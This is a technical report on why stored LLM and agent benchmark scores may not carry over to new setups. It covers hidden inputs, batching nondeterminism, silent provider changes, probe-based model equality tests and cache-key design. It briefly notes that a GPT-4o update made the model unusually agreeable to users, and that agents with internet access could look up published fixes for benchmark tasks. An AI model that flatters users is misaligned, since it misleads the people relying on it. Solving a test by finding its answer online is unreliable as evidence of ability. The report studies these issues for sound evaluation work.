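Sampling error did not cause these changes. The models always chose the most probable token, and when Kang and Yoo twice ran a mathematics benchmark that never fetches anything, the verdicts matched on all 150 problems. Once they disabled the Wikipedia fetch, repeated runs of the exam questions also matched on all 153. Someone who saw only the totals could easily have mistaken the effect of Wikipedia for run-to-run variation.

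Whether the program uses the network also depends on the agents' roles. In some experiments, Kang and Yoo gave every agent a fixed role that does not involve searching, so the program never contacted Wikipedia. An engineer who checked only that configuration for network traffic would find none and might leave the network out of the run record.

Network access that an evaluator grants on purpose can also have unintended effects. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the packages their tasks required. The tasks come from real bugs that maintainers have since fixed, so agents could also find the solutions online. CAISI searched its logs with an automated tool and confirmed successful cases by hand. It found that online solutions had helped an agent on very few of the 498 tasks, though it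 warns that the tool may have missed some.

The effect on the total was probably well under one point, but the affected verdicts no longer measure the ability to repair a program. What an agent can reach also changes over time. If someone publishes a fix after A's run, B's agent may find it even under the same network rules.

### Defaults, prompts and scoring rules

The program that Kang and Yoo used for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, runs a general-purpose Llama model unless the user names another. Their experiment required a Qwen model trained for coding, so a user who forgets to name it gets a complete run and a plausible score for the wrong model. The program also uses 16-bit arithmetic if the model's name contains "llama" and 32-bit arithmetic otherwise, so renaming a local copy of a model might change its numerical precision.

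Another option, the threshold for deciding when to reuse a cache, had no effect because the part of the program that runs the mathematics agents drops the user's value and applies the default. Kang and Yoo's first comparison of several thresholds gave nearly the same numbers for all of them. A run record that copied the command line would have listed thresholds that the program never applied. Kang and Yoo then set the value in a second place and confirmed that it took effect by counting how often the program refused to reuse a cache. The count fell from 32 to 17, 4 and 0 as they raised the threshold.

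The same question can also reach the model as different text. With cache sharing on, the program added an extra line break to the MMLU prompts and split the text into tokens differently. Kang and Yoo gave the model these altered tokens without any shared cache, and its score on 300 questions fell from 66.0% to 59.3%. They do not report a significance test. A hash of the prompt text would detect the extra line break, but not a change in how identical text is split into tokens.

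Scoring rules have defaults too. The released code marks an exam answer as correct if the right letter appears anywhere in the response. Under that rule, cache sharing reduced the number of correct answers by 43 out of 300. Under four stricter rules, the reduction was between 28 and 31 for the same responses, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

A scorer also needs a rule for attempts that fail for technical reasons. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* that one benchmark reported an ordinary score of 0% for runs in which the server had rejected every request. If an evaluator stores only verdicts, someone reusing the results cannot tell whether the model failed a task or the container crashed.

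### Tool order and the hash seed

Python programs often keep items in a set, which has no fixed order. Python arranges the items using a number it computes for each one. For text, this number depends on a hash seed that normally changes each time the program starts. A harness that turns a set of tools into a list may therefore show the model the same tools in a different order on each run.

Bounite and Iklassov measured how the seed affected the verdicts of seven agents on a security benchmark of 400 cases. With a fixed seed, repeated runs were identical for every agent. Changing the seed altered up to 17 percent of an agent's verdicts, but the total score moved by at most 5 points because many of the changes cancelled out. The seed affected verdicts only by changing the order of the tools, since a case got the same verdict whenever two seeds produced the same order.

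Fixing the order of the tools makes the result repeatable, but the order chosen still affects the score. Sorting the tools alphabetically instead of in reverse changed the scores of three agents by up to 19 points. Two agents that were 0.4 points apart in one order were 12.6 points apart in the other. Runs with the same seed matched exactly, so these differences are not sampling error.

Individual verdicts are riskier to reuse than the total when changes cancel out in this way. Suppose B keeps A's 62 passes and reruns only the 38 failures with a new seed. B will count the failures that become passes but miss the stored passes that would have become failures, so its total will be too high.

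*Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), which presents a benchmark for managing home energy use, describes code that derives its random seeds from Python's hash function. Setting the usual random seeds does not make such a run repeatable unless the user also fixes the hash seed with the environment variable PYTHONHASHSEED.

Some environment differences are harmless. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports rerunning a released analysis on Python 3.10, although it required 3.11 or later, and getting differences of around 10⁻¹⁵. On Python 3.12, all six tables matched byte for byte. The suspected cause is that the older version added numbers in a different order, but the paper does not isolate it. A byte comparison would reject the Python 3.10 rerun, even though no reader of the tables would notice a difference.

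### What harness users report

In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often evaluation software has problems with things outside it. They collected 19,638 GitHub issues (user reports and requests) from 57 harnesses. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 377 by hand, and a language model whose labels closely matched theirs classified the rest. In total, 16,560 of the issues were about running evaluations.

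The largest share of issues, 41.4 percent, arose where a harness loads models, datasets and judges. Of the issues about preparing a model, 48.5 percent involved connections to remote models, including expired credentials, changed addresses and rate limits. Of the installation issues, 36.2 percent came from incompatible environments or from outside software and services that had changed or failed. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses offer a ready-made container image. Users of the others have to build their own environment, so two laboratories with the same harness version may have different packages.

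About 7 percent of the classified issues were configuration errors, such as unsuitable defaults or settings that never reach the code. This category would include the threshold that Kang and Yoo's program did not use.

Issue counts are a poor guide to how much a problem affects scores, because people report what they notice. Someone will report an expired password that stops a run, but a live call to Wikipedia that changes a few answers may go unnoticed because the run still finishes. Zhao and colleagues note that infrastructure faults can appear as small shifts in a score. Few harnesses help users detect such shifts. Only 22.8 percent estimate the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8 percent raise an alert when performance drops between runs.

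### What to compare first

The checklist below is for someone deciding whether a stored score fits a new setup. Its order is approximate because the measurements come from different benchmarks and models. The model comes first because an error there makes the other checks pointless. Time limits come after the measured effects because nobody cited here has measured them separately, but they belong higher on the list for slow agents.

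| Check | Largest effect measured | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran, and which settings took effect | Not measured; the score may belong to another model | Not applicable |
| What the harness carries from one request to the next | 37 points | Yes |
| Order of tools, and the hash seed | 19 points for order, 5 for the seed | Yes; runs with the same seed were identical |
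| Which coding harness, and its limits on turns and tokens | 8 points | Only the largest gap |
| Exact prompt, including its division into tokens | 6.7 points | No test reported |
| Memory and processor, both reserved amount and kill limit | 6 points | Yes between the extremes, no up to 3x |
| Scoring rule, and the treatment of crashed attempts | 5 points for the scoring rule | Yes; the responses were the same |
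| Live network access | 3.3 points | Yes; runs agreed once the fetch was off |
| Time limit, and the time of day | Not measured separately | Unknown |
| Python version, with the same code and data | About 10⁻¹⁵ | Too small to affect a verdict |

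## Whether a hosted model is still the one that was tested

Laboratory A's cache key contains the model's name, and laboratory B can send requests to the same name today. But the name is a weak entry in the key because it identifies a service whose parts the provider can change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the typical parts: weights, system prompts, document retrieval, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

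In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

### Referential stability

When a security researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, the report lists the affected versions, so anyone can check whether they have one. Ristea and Mavroudis call the property that makes this possible referential stability. A name is referentially stable if everyone who uses it reaches the same system, at every time and place the claim is meant to cover. A claim is bound if its name is stable in this sense and leads to a system, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluators tested, but nobody can recover that system from the name.

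Formally, a resolution is a function from a set of names *I* to a set of system configurations *S*, with the symbol ⊥ for a name that leads nowhere:

*r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

The configuration a name reaches may depend on the time, the user or the region. If *r*(*i*; *c*) is what name *i* reaches in circumstances *c*, then:

- stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds when *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in the context *C*.
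- A claim about *i*, for use in *C*, is bound when stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

Stability depends on context, so a claim can be bound for one user and unbound for another. If the provider changed nothing during the week of A's run but updated the model a month later, A's 62% is bound for A's comparisons that week but not for an auditor who reads it at the end of the year.

A name is stable only if it always reaches the same configuration, but Ristea and Mavroudis count it as unstable only if it reaches materially different ones. A name that switches to a new server running the same weights with the same results is therefore neither stable nor unstable. This matters little for reuse, which is sound whenever the distribution of results is unchanged. B can use an unbound score if somebody shows that the distribution has not changed.

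### The system_fingerprint measurement

One of OpenAI's APIs returns a field called system_fingerprint with each response. OpenAI documents the field as an identifier for the backend configuration and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, in groups of 100 requests. They used the same account, prompt and seed, with the temperature at 0, so any variation must have come from OpenAI's side.

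| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, and the figures support that. If A had recorded one fingerprint with its score, B would probably see a different one even if nothing relevant had changed.

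Ristea and Mavroudis also conclude that dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration, which is harder to establish. The fingerprint is a label whose meaning OpenAI does not publicly document, so a new value could reflect new weights, a different type of processor or a routine restart. They count the fingerprints but do not compare the responses that came with them, so their measurement does not show whether the model behaved differently.

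The fingerprint seems to depend partly on the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to at the time, and these made up 94 percent of the snapshot's fingerprints. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared none with any other model name. This pattern would arise if each fingerprint identified a snapshot combined with a particular server setup. If so, a user might be able to detect that an alias had moved when it began returning another snapshot's fingerprints. But OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

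### Batch size

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers all matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

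The same request can produce different outputs mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size varies with the load. The kernels, or routines that carry out each operation, may divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The totals then differ slightly, which can change the chosen token, as it does with prefix reuse. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one gives exactly the same numbers. The server is deterministic given every request it is handling, but each user knows only their own. The load is therefore a hidden input (*h*), although it looks like chance (*ε*) to A.

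A fixed seed does not solve the problem because it controls only the random sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The effect also persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The effect is therefore more likely to change a model's output when two plausible commands have similar probabilities than when one command has a probability near 1.

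Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant operations cut the number of tokens a server can produce by up to 74 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification.

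The slowdown from deterministic serving may be shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few settings that make the choice of kernel depend on the batch. It reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs. An evaluator who runs an open model can choose such a mode, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to use one.

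### Precision and prefix caching

Prefix reuse can change an agent's trajectory even when the server handles one request at a time. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, trajectories diverged far more often with 4-bit weights than with 16-bit weights. To check that this did not depend on the order of requests, the researchers averaged over ten random orders of the 80 agent episodes and started a fresh server for each pass. In all ten orders, trajectories diverged more with every compressed format than with the 16-bit version.

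Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, could have this effect in two ways. It might bring the two leading tokens closer together, making near ties more common, or it might enlarge the numerical change that caching causes. *Same Request, Different Answer* measured both. At three bits, compared with 16, near ties were only about 1.2 times as common, but caching changed the gap between the two leading tokens by 4.9 times as much.

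The researchers then converted the four-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, keeping the rounded values, and ran them with the 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9 to 33.4 percent of episodes. Most of the increase therefore came from the arithmetic the serving program uses for compressed weights, and much less from the rounding of the weights. A run record that lists the weight file but not the serving program and its version would omit the more important cause.

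Caching also changed results more often in longer tasks. At 16 bits, it changed 3.5 percent of answers to single mathematics questions but 37.4 percent of agent episodes, which chained about ten requests each.

A default setting in the serving program llama.cpp added another source of variation. Since October 2025, llama.cpp has also stored whole conversations in a second cache unless the user turns it off. When the researchers repeated the cached run at four bits, 31 of 80 episodes changed with this second cache on and 1 of 80 with it off.

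All these tests used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. The percentages may not apply to hosted frontier models, whose servers also batch requests and may discard cached values under load.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that reduced the quality of Claude's responses that August and September. None of them came with a new model name, and Anthropic does not usually publish details of such faults.

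From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Users who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. If A had run its benchmark in that hour, and each attempt had stayed on the server it first reached, about 16 of the 100 tasks would have run on the wrong servers, and A's record would not have shown which ones.

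A separate misconfiguration made some models occasionally produce tokens that were clearly wrong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or syntax errors in code. It affected Anthropic's own interface but not the same models on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so two laboratories could have tested the same model in the same week, only one of them with the fault. The third problem was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

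Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A similar overall score on a rerun is therefore weak evidence that the model is still served the same way. Anthropic says it has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it will run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

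Product software can change results as well, even when the model and its servers are sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour.
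- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3 percent drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

If A had used Claude Code as its harness, its score could have fallen while the model name and the API stayed the same. Such changes in the tool are easier to catch than server faults because they alter what it sends to the API. A cache key covering the complete request, including headers, should miss after each change, and a record of the tool's version would help explain why.

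### What a user can do

Four measures are available without the provider's help. (Cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a statement of what it is running, requires the provider to take part.)

| Measure | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model name | A move of the alias to a newer snapshot | Changes to serving software, filters or hardware behind the dated name |
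| Expiry time | Reuse of very old responses | Any change within the period |
| Fixed probe prompts, compared statistically | Changes large enough to shift the responses to the probes | Small or rare changes, and those that affect only other prompts |
| Local weights with a hash | Any change to the weight file | Changes to the serving program, its settings or the processor |

Expiry can fail when a provider reverses an update. If a change like the one to GPT-4o reached the API and A stored a response the next day, a one-week cache would keep returning that response for about five days after the provider restored the old behaviour.

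### Comparing a new sample with a stored one

Of the four measures, only probe prompts test how a hosted model behaves. A collects several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts when it runs the benchmark. B later sends the same prompts with the same settings, and a statistical test checks whether the two samples could plausibly come from one distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to make this comparison. The paper tests providers against a model's published weights, but notes that a user can also compare a service with its own earlier output.

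The test measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Let *k*(A,A) be the average similarity between two of A's responses, *k*(B,B) the average between two of B's, and *k*(A,B) the average between one of each. The distance between the samples is

*D* = *k*(A,A) + *k*(B,B) − 2*k*(A,B)

If the model has not changed, responses from different samples should resemble each other as much as responses from the same sample, and *D* will be close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 12, 13 and 8 matching positions. Then *D* = 12 + 13 − 2 × 8 = 9. To check whether 9 is unusually large, B shuffles the responses between the two samples many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance of 9 or more, B concludes that the distribution has changed.

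*k*(A,A) requires at least two responses to each prompt. A benchmark run often stores only one attempt per task, so A has to collect its probe responses separately when it runs the benchmark, because the old model may not be available later. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative for models with public weights. It compares one response from the service with about 100 from a local copy and checks whether the service's tokens rank among the copy's as chance would predict. In principle, B could apply this test to the single responses A has already stored.

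In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, Gao and colleagues' test typically detected changes such as quantization and watermarking in about three trials out of four (median power 77.4 percent). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from its responses to Wikipedia prompts, so a change to the weights may affect responses on subjects far from the one it was intended for.

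Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would alter the model's output.

Ristea and Mavroudis measured labels, not outputs, so their data do not show, as they argue, that the variation in OpenAI's fingerprints is enough to defeat methods that treat a model's outputs as a direct proxy for the model. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Azure's and Deepinfra's services passed every test, although both providers presumably batch requests. Ordinary serving variation therefore does not seem to make a service fail every time.

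The choice of prompts affects what the test can find. Groq's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia text but failed with coding problems, so A should take its probes from tasks like those in its benchmark. The test will probably still miss rare faults. Anthropic's routing error, at its initial rate of 0.8 percent, would have affected about 2 of 250 probe responses.

A provider that recognized the probes could also tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing one set of probes, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second, regularly changed set private.

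At the 5 percent threshold, an auditor who tests an unchanged model every week for a year should expect two or three false alarms. Even a real change in the responses may not affect the benchmark score. Across pairs of Llama services and versions, the distance accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed. If B's test detects a change, B should treat A's 62% as unconfirmed and rerun at least some of the tasks.

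### Local weights

A laboratory that runs an open model itself can keep the weight file and its hash to identify which weights produced a result. The same weights can still produce different outputs, because even a deterministic calculation may give a different value on another processor or software version, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. The laboratory therefore also has to record the processor, software version, weight format and cache settings.

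Exact repetition is practical for small runs. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, turning off prefix reuse raised the average time per request from 0.29 to 0.87 seconds. Restarting the server took 2.2 seconds and cleared everything it had kept from earlier requests, so a laboratory that sends its requests one at a time in a fixed order can keep prefix reuse on and restart before each run. A can do none of this with a closed model, whose weights it cannot hold or hash.

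## Deciding what to declare, record or leave out

Laboratory A can pin its container image but not the model behind a provider's name, and some of the settings it could pin have no effect on the score. To decide how to treat an input, A can ask whether it can change the result and whether A can fix it to an exact value. The answers lead to one of three treatments:

- If the input can change the result and A can fix it, A declares it, so that a different value causes a miss.
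- If the input can change the result but A cannot fix it, A records what it knows and sets an expiry time or a re-check.
- If the input cannot change the result, A leaves it out of the key and writes down the evidence.

If nobody has tested an input, A should assume that it can change the result.

### Applying the test

The image contents, memory limits and harness version are all inputs to declare. A hosted model is an input to record, because A can note its name, the date and any version the provider returns, but cannot hold the model constant.

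The choice between an expiry time and a re-check depends on whether A can observe the change. Bernstein is a tool that runs AI agents on code repositories. According to its documentation, *Cache policy engine*, it treats a stored output as fresh while the files the agent changed still have the same contents and the repository has advanced by no more than a set number of commits. This check doesn't depend on the date, so two people with the same repository get the same result. Bernstein uses a time limit only for tasks that depend on the outside world, such as web research. For a hosted model, A needs both a time limit and the probe prompts described above.

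Leaving an input out requires evidence that it doesn't affect the result. Kang and Yoo's program sets temperature to 1.0 and top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, to 0.9. Neither setting has any effect because the program turns sampling off, and the software library prints a warning about this on every call. A key could omit both settings, but it would still need to include whether sampling is on, because the evidence applies only while sampling is off.

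*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an agent that its developers keep updating, relies on weaker evidence. Its method reuses verdicts from earlier versions of the agent if they have been stable. Let *p* be the share of recent runs in which the agent passed a task. The method reuses the usual verdict when

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) ≤ *τ*

where *τ* is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. With ten recent runs and a tolerance of 0.1, a task qualifies if it passed at least nine times or failed at least nine times. Suppose 70 of A's tasks qualify, so A runs only the other 30. If an update breaks five of the 70 that used to pass, the score will be five points too high, and A will not notice because it has not run them. The history is evidence about earlier versions, and the argument for extending it to a new one assumes that the update is modest.

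### Too few inputs and too many

Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, report that most software build scripts declare too few dependencies, which leads to incorrect outputs, and also too many, which leads to needless rebuilding. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) explains how missing dependencies cause errors in Make, a widely used build tool. Make rebuilds a program only when a declared file changes, so it keeps the old program if an engineer edits an undeclared file.

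Bernstein's documentation contains an example of each mistake. Its older caches did not compare the model version, the repository commit or the description of the agent's tools, so a stored output could be reused after a model upgrade. The new key always includes all three, but it also includes a hash of the cache policy, and the policy file contains the expiry time. Changing the expiry from seven days to eight would presumably make every earlier entry unreachable, although the expiry time cannot have affected the outputs.

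A would have the same problem if it put the job's start time in its cache key. No two requests would match, so the cache would save nothing. The extra runs could also mislead people. If a rerun gave 60% instead of 62%, someone might look for a cause that does not exist.

### A run record for laboratory A

The record below describes A's March run, with invented values and shortened hashes. An image digest is a hash of the image's contents. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package the harness installs.

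| Input | Value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One hash per task, covering its text and starting files; hash of the full list 7c1e… | Declared |
| Harness | Commit 4b2d…, no uncommitted edits; lockfile hash 91fa… | Declared |
| Container image | Digest c03b… | Declared |
| Resource limits | 2 processor cores; 4 GB of memory reserved, 12 GB kill limit; 30 minutes; 50 steps | Declared |
| Network policy | Off, except for the harness's calls to the model | Declared |
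| Tools | Command line and file editor; hash of their descriptions, in order, d5e8… | Declared |
| Decoding settings | Sampling on, temperature 0.7, top_p 1.0, at most 8,192 tokens per response | Declared |
| Repetition number | 1 | Declared |
| Scorer | Commit e7a0…; hash of the tests 2f66… | Declared |
| Judge model | None | Declared |
| Model reference | Provider's address and dated model name | Declared |
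| Model version returned by the provider | Same as the dated name on every call | Recorded; compare with a fresh call before reuse |
| Serving software, weight format, prefix caching | Not disclosed | Recorded; entries expire after 30 days |
| Probe responses | 250 responses, hash a94c… | Recorded; repeat the probes before reuse |
| Processor model; date and duration of each call | Listed in the log | Recorded |
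| Job identifier | 4812 | Left out of every key; a search found it in no message or file the model could read |

The tests have their own hash so that correcting a test does not make the stored trajectories look out of date. Each task also has its own hash, which lets A keep its results for the tasks it has not edited.

The record should contain the values the run used, which may differ from those in the instructions. Kang and Yoo took their settings from the code because its defaults sometimes disagreed with its documentation. The code also fixes the number of exam questions at 153, with no command-line option to change it, so a copy of the command would not include that number.

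*Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) automates this step. Each of its experiments writes a file containing the exact command, a hash of the resolved parameters (the settings after the program fills in the defaults), the package versions, the hardware and the time. The file also lists the code's commit and whether the researchers had edited the code since, because two runs with the same commit can still use different code.

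*Same Request, Different Answer* recommends reporting the serving program, its version, the weight format and all cache settings, just as researchers already report decoding settings. Laboratory A cannot report these details for a hosted model. If A writes "not disclosed", laboratory B at least knows that A looked for the information, which B could not tell from a blank.

A record can be accurate and still omit what a later user needs. Docker has published a kit that runs evaluation commands and records each command, its output, exit code, duration and where it ran, along with a digest of the evaluation's configuration. The exit code would help B distinguish a crash from an ordinary failure. But Docker's example record has no image digest, so B could not tell whether its own environment matched.

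### Separate keys for responses, trajectories and verdicts

A could hash all the declared inputs into a single key, but then a small correction to the scorer would make every stored response unusable. It is better to give each layer its own key, with only the inputs that can affect that layer:

*K*(response) = hash(model reference, messages, tools, decoding settings, repetition number)

*K*(trajectory) = hash(model reference, task, harness, image, limits, network policy, tools, decoding settings, repetition number)

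*K*(verdict) = hash(final files, tests, scorer, judge, image, limits, network policy)

The response key can omit the image because anything in the image that has affected the conversation is already in the messages. The verdict key starts with the files the agent left behind, so each verdict applies to the exact repair that the tests ran on. If a task needs a judge model, the verdict key must also include the judge's instructions, its settings and whatever part of the trajectory the judge reads.

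| Only this changes | Responses | Trajectories | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | All survive | All survive | None survive |
| Image | All survive, but each is usable only while the messages match | None survive | None survive |
| Job identifier | All survive | All survive | All survive |

When only the scorer changes, A reruns the tests on the 100 stored repairs and makes no model calls. *Spark-LLM-Eval* has a replay mode that suits this, because it stops with an error when a response isn't in the cache instead of calling the model. If A expects to reuse every response and gets an error, something other than the scorer has changed.

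When the image changes, A has to run all 100 attempts again, but the response cache can still supply the early steps of each one. To keep the time limit comparable, the harness should count each stored call's original duration toward it. A could also use separate digests for the image the agent works in and the image the tests run in. A could then reuse the trajectories after a change to the test image. After a change to the agent's image, any rerun attempt that ended with the same files as before could keep its earlier verdict.

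Changing the job identifier has no effect if it never appears in the model's input. If the harness works in a folder named after the job, the name can appear in tool outputs and cause misses. Using the same folder name in every container can prevent this. For builds, Spall and colleagues similarly suggest replacing each user's home directory with a placeholder. They also suggest detecting the processor's features beforehand and passing them to the compiler in the command, which turns a hidden dependency into a declared input.

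A may later discover that a stored result is wrong. Bernstein has a command that permanently blocks such an entry and everything derived from it, and lists the runs that used them. To do the same, A would have to store a reference to the trajectory alongside each verdict, and a list of the 100 verdicts alongside the total.

### Finding undeclared inputs

A can apply the test only to inputs it has thought of. To find the others, it can block access to undeclared resources, trace what a program uses, vary one factor at a time or compare two machines.

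Blocking is the most direct of these. A can run its scorer in a sandbox like Bazel's, with the network off, and keep only the declared outputs, as VirtusLab's *Sandboxing* describes for build steps. If the scorer needs an undeclared file, it will usually fail.

Some programs continue after a request is blocked. Kang and Yoo's program, for example, would insert its placeholder for the Wikipedia article and finish normally. A should therefore log every refused request rather than rely on crashes. Blocking also can't reveal inputs that are always available to the program, such as the clock and the processor, or anything that happens on the provider's side of a permitted model call.

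Tracing records which files a program opens as it runs normally. Spall and colleagues built Rattle, which uses tracing so that engineers do not have to declare any dependencies. Rattle hashes the files that each command reads and writes, and skips the command next time if the hashes match. *LaForge* (2021) also traces the programs that a command starts. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) uses traces to check that no file access in a build could cause a fault. A could adapt this approach by comparing a trace with its list of declared inputs.

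A trace shows that a program read a file, but not whether the contents affected the result. It also covers only that run, so it would miss the Wikipedia request in Kang and Yoo's runs with fixed roles. A trace of files also misses other inputs. Spall and colleagues list commands whose output depends on the time, randomness or the machine, and recommend rerunning some of them every time.

To find out whether an input matters, A can change it and keep everything else the same. This is also the best way to get evidence for leaving an input out. But the result applies only to the values A tried, under the same other settings. A test of temperature with sampling off would show no effect, and a test of memory limits might show none if the model never installs large packages. With only 100 tasks, A could also miss a small effect.

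The last method is to run the same work on two machines. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) recommends building a project in two environments and comparing the logs. VirtusLab's *Execution Log Analysis* advises looking for a hidden input if an output differs although all the recorded inputs match. Tweag acknowledges that no choice of environments works in every case. Any input that is the same on both machines stays hidden. Two machines at laboratory A probably share a network, a provider and an image store, so it would be better to use a machine at laboratory B as the second one.

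Byte differences between outputs do not always matter. VirtusLab's *Non-Determinism Sources* recommends comparing the meaning of two outputs, such as the rows of a table, before comparing their bytes. In one case, the layout of a database file varied between runs. Exporting the contents as text and loading them into a fresh file made the outputs identical. The team could then reuse them, and an analysis that had taken over 12 hours each night could run as part of the checks on proposed code changes.

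If A compares whole attempts on two machines, random sampling will hide the effect of the environment. A can avoid this by using stored responses in replay mode on both machines. As long as the tool outputs are the same as in the original run, every request should match a stored response, and the first miss marks the first step at which something differed. This check can't detect a difference that never reaches the messages, such as a changed library that only the tests use, so A also has to compare the verdicts.

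### A setting recorded but not compared

A key can fail even when its designers have a sound rule. An example is Runway, a tool described in *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026), which the software company MasterControl uses to measure how fast different serving programs run a model. Runway stores each measurement under a path made up of the dataset, machine type, model, serving program and version, input and output lengths, and number of simultaneous requests. Before reusing a measurement, it also compares a fingerprint of four other settings, such as the length of the test. The rule is that anything that changes a result must change the path or the fingerprint.

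Runway records the serving program's configuration but does not compare it before reusing a measurement. An engineer who changes the configuration has to give the run a new experiment name, which becomes part of the path. If the engineer forgets, Runway returns the old measurement as if it applied to the new configuration.

Reusing an outdated result could cause a large error. In one comparison with 64 simultaneous requests, the program vLLM handled 20.9 requests a second, about 8 percent more than TensorRT-LLM's 19.3. TensorRT-LLM reached that speed only after a change to one scheduling setting, which made it 2.55 times as fast according to MasterControl's notes. If the whole gain applies at this load, TensorRT-LLM handled about 7.6 requests a second before the change. An engineer who changed the setting but kept the old experiment name would get 7.6 from the cache, and vLLM would appear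 almost 2.8 times as fast as TensorRT-LLM.

Runway rejects any plan in which two configurations would write to the same path. This prevents collisions within a plan, but presumably doesn't detect edits to a configuration file between runs. The settings for each program and model are already in a single file, so adding a hash of them to the fingerprint would be simple. Hashing the resolved settings would be better than hashing the file's text, because adding a comment would not cause a cache miss.

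Runway also identifies datasets by name alone. If someone replaced the prompts and kept the name, the old measurements would still match. A would create the same risk in its benchmark if it recorded the memory limits but left them out of its trajectory key.

### Alias drift and silent failures in ForkSCOPE

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system with a stricter key that still had undeclared inputs. The system uses language models to read many analyses of the same data and map the forks, the questions on which analysts made different choices. It stores each model response under a hash of the prompt, model identifier, input and required output format, so changing a prompt causes a miss, and repeating an unchanged stage returns identical bytes.

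An audit of the system found that some model identifiers were aliases, so the hash would stay the same if the provider pointed them to a different model version. It also found that the system reread a folder outside the cache to get some information about the analyses, and that this step could fail without an error message if the folder was missing. Balaji and colleagues now record the exact model version at each call and treat a failed read as an error.

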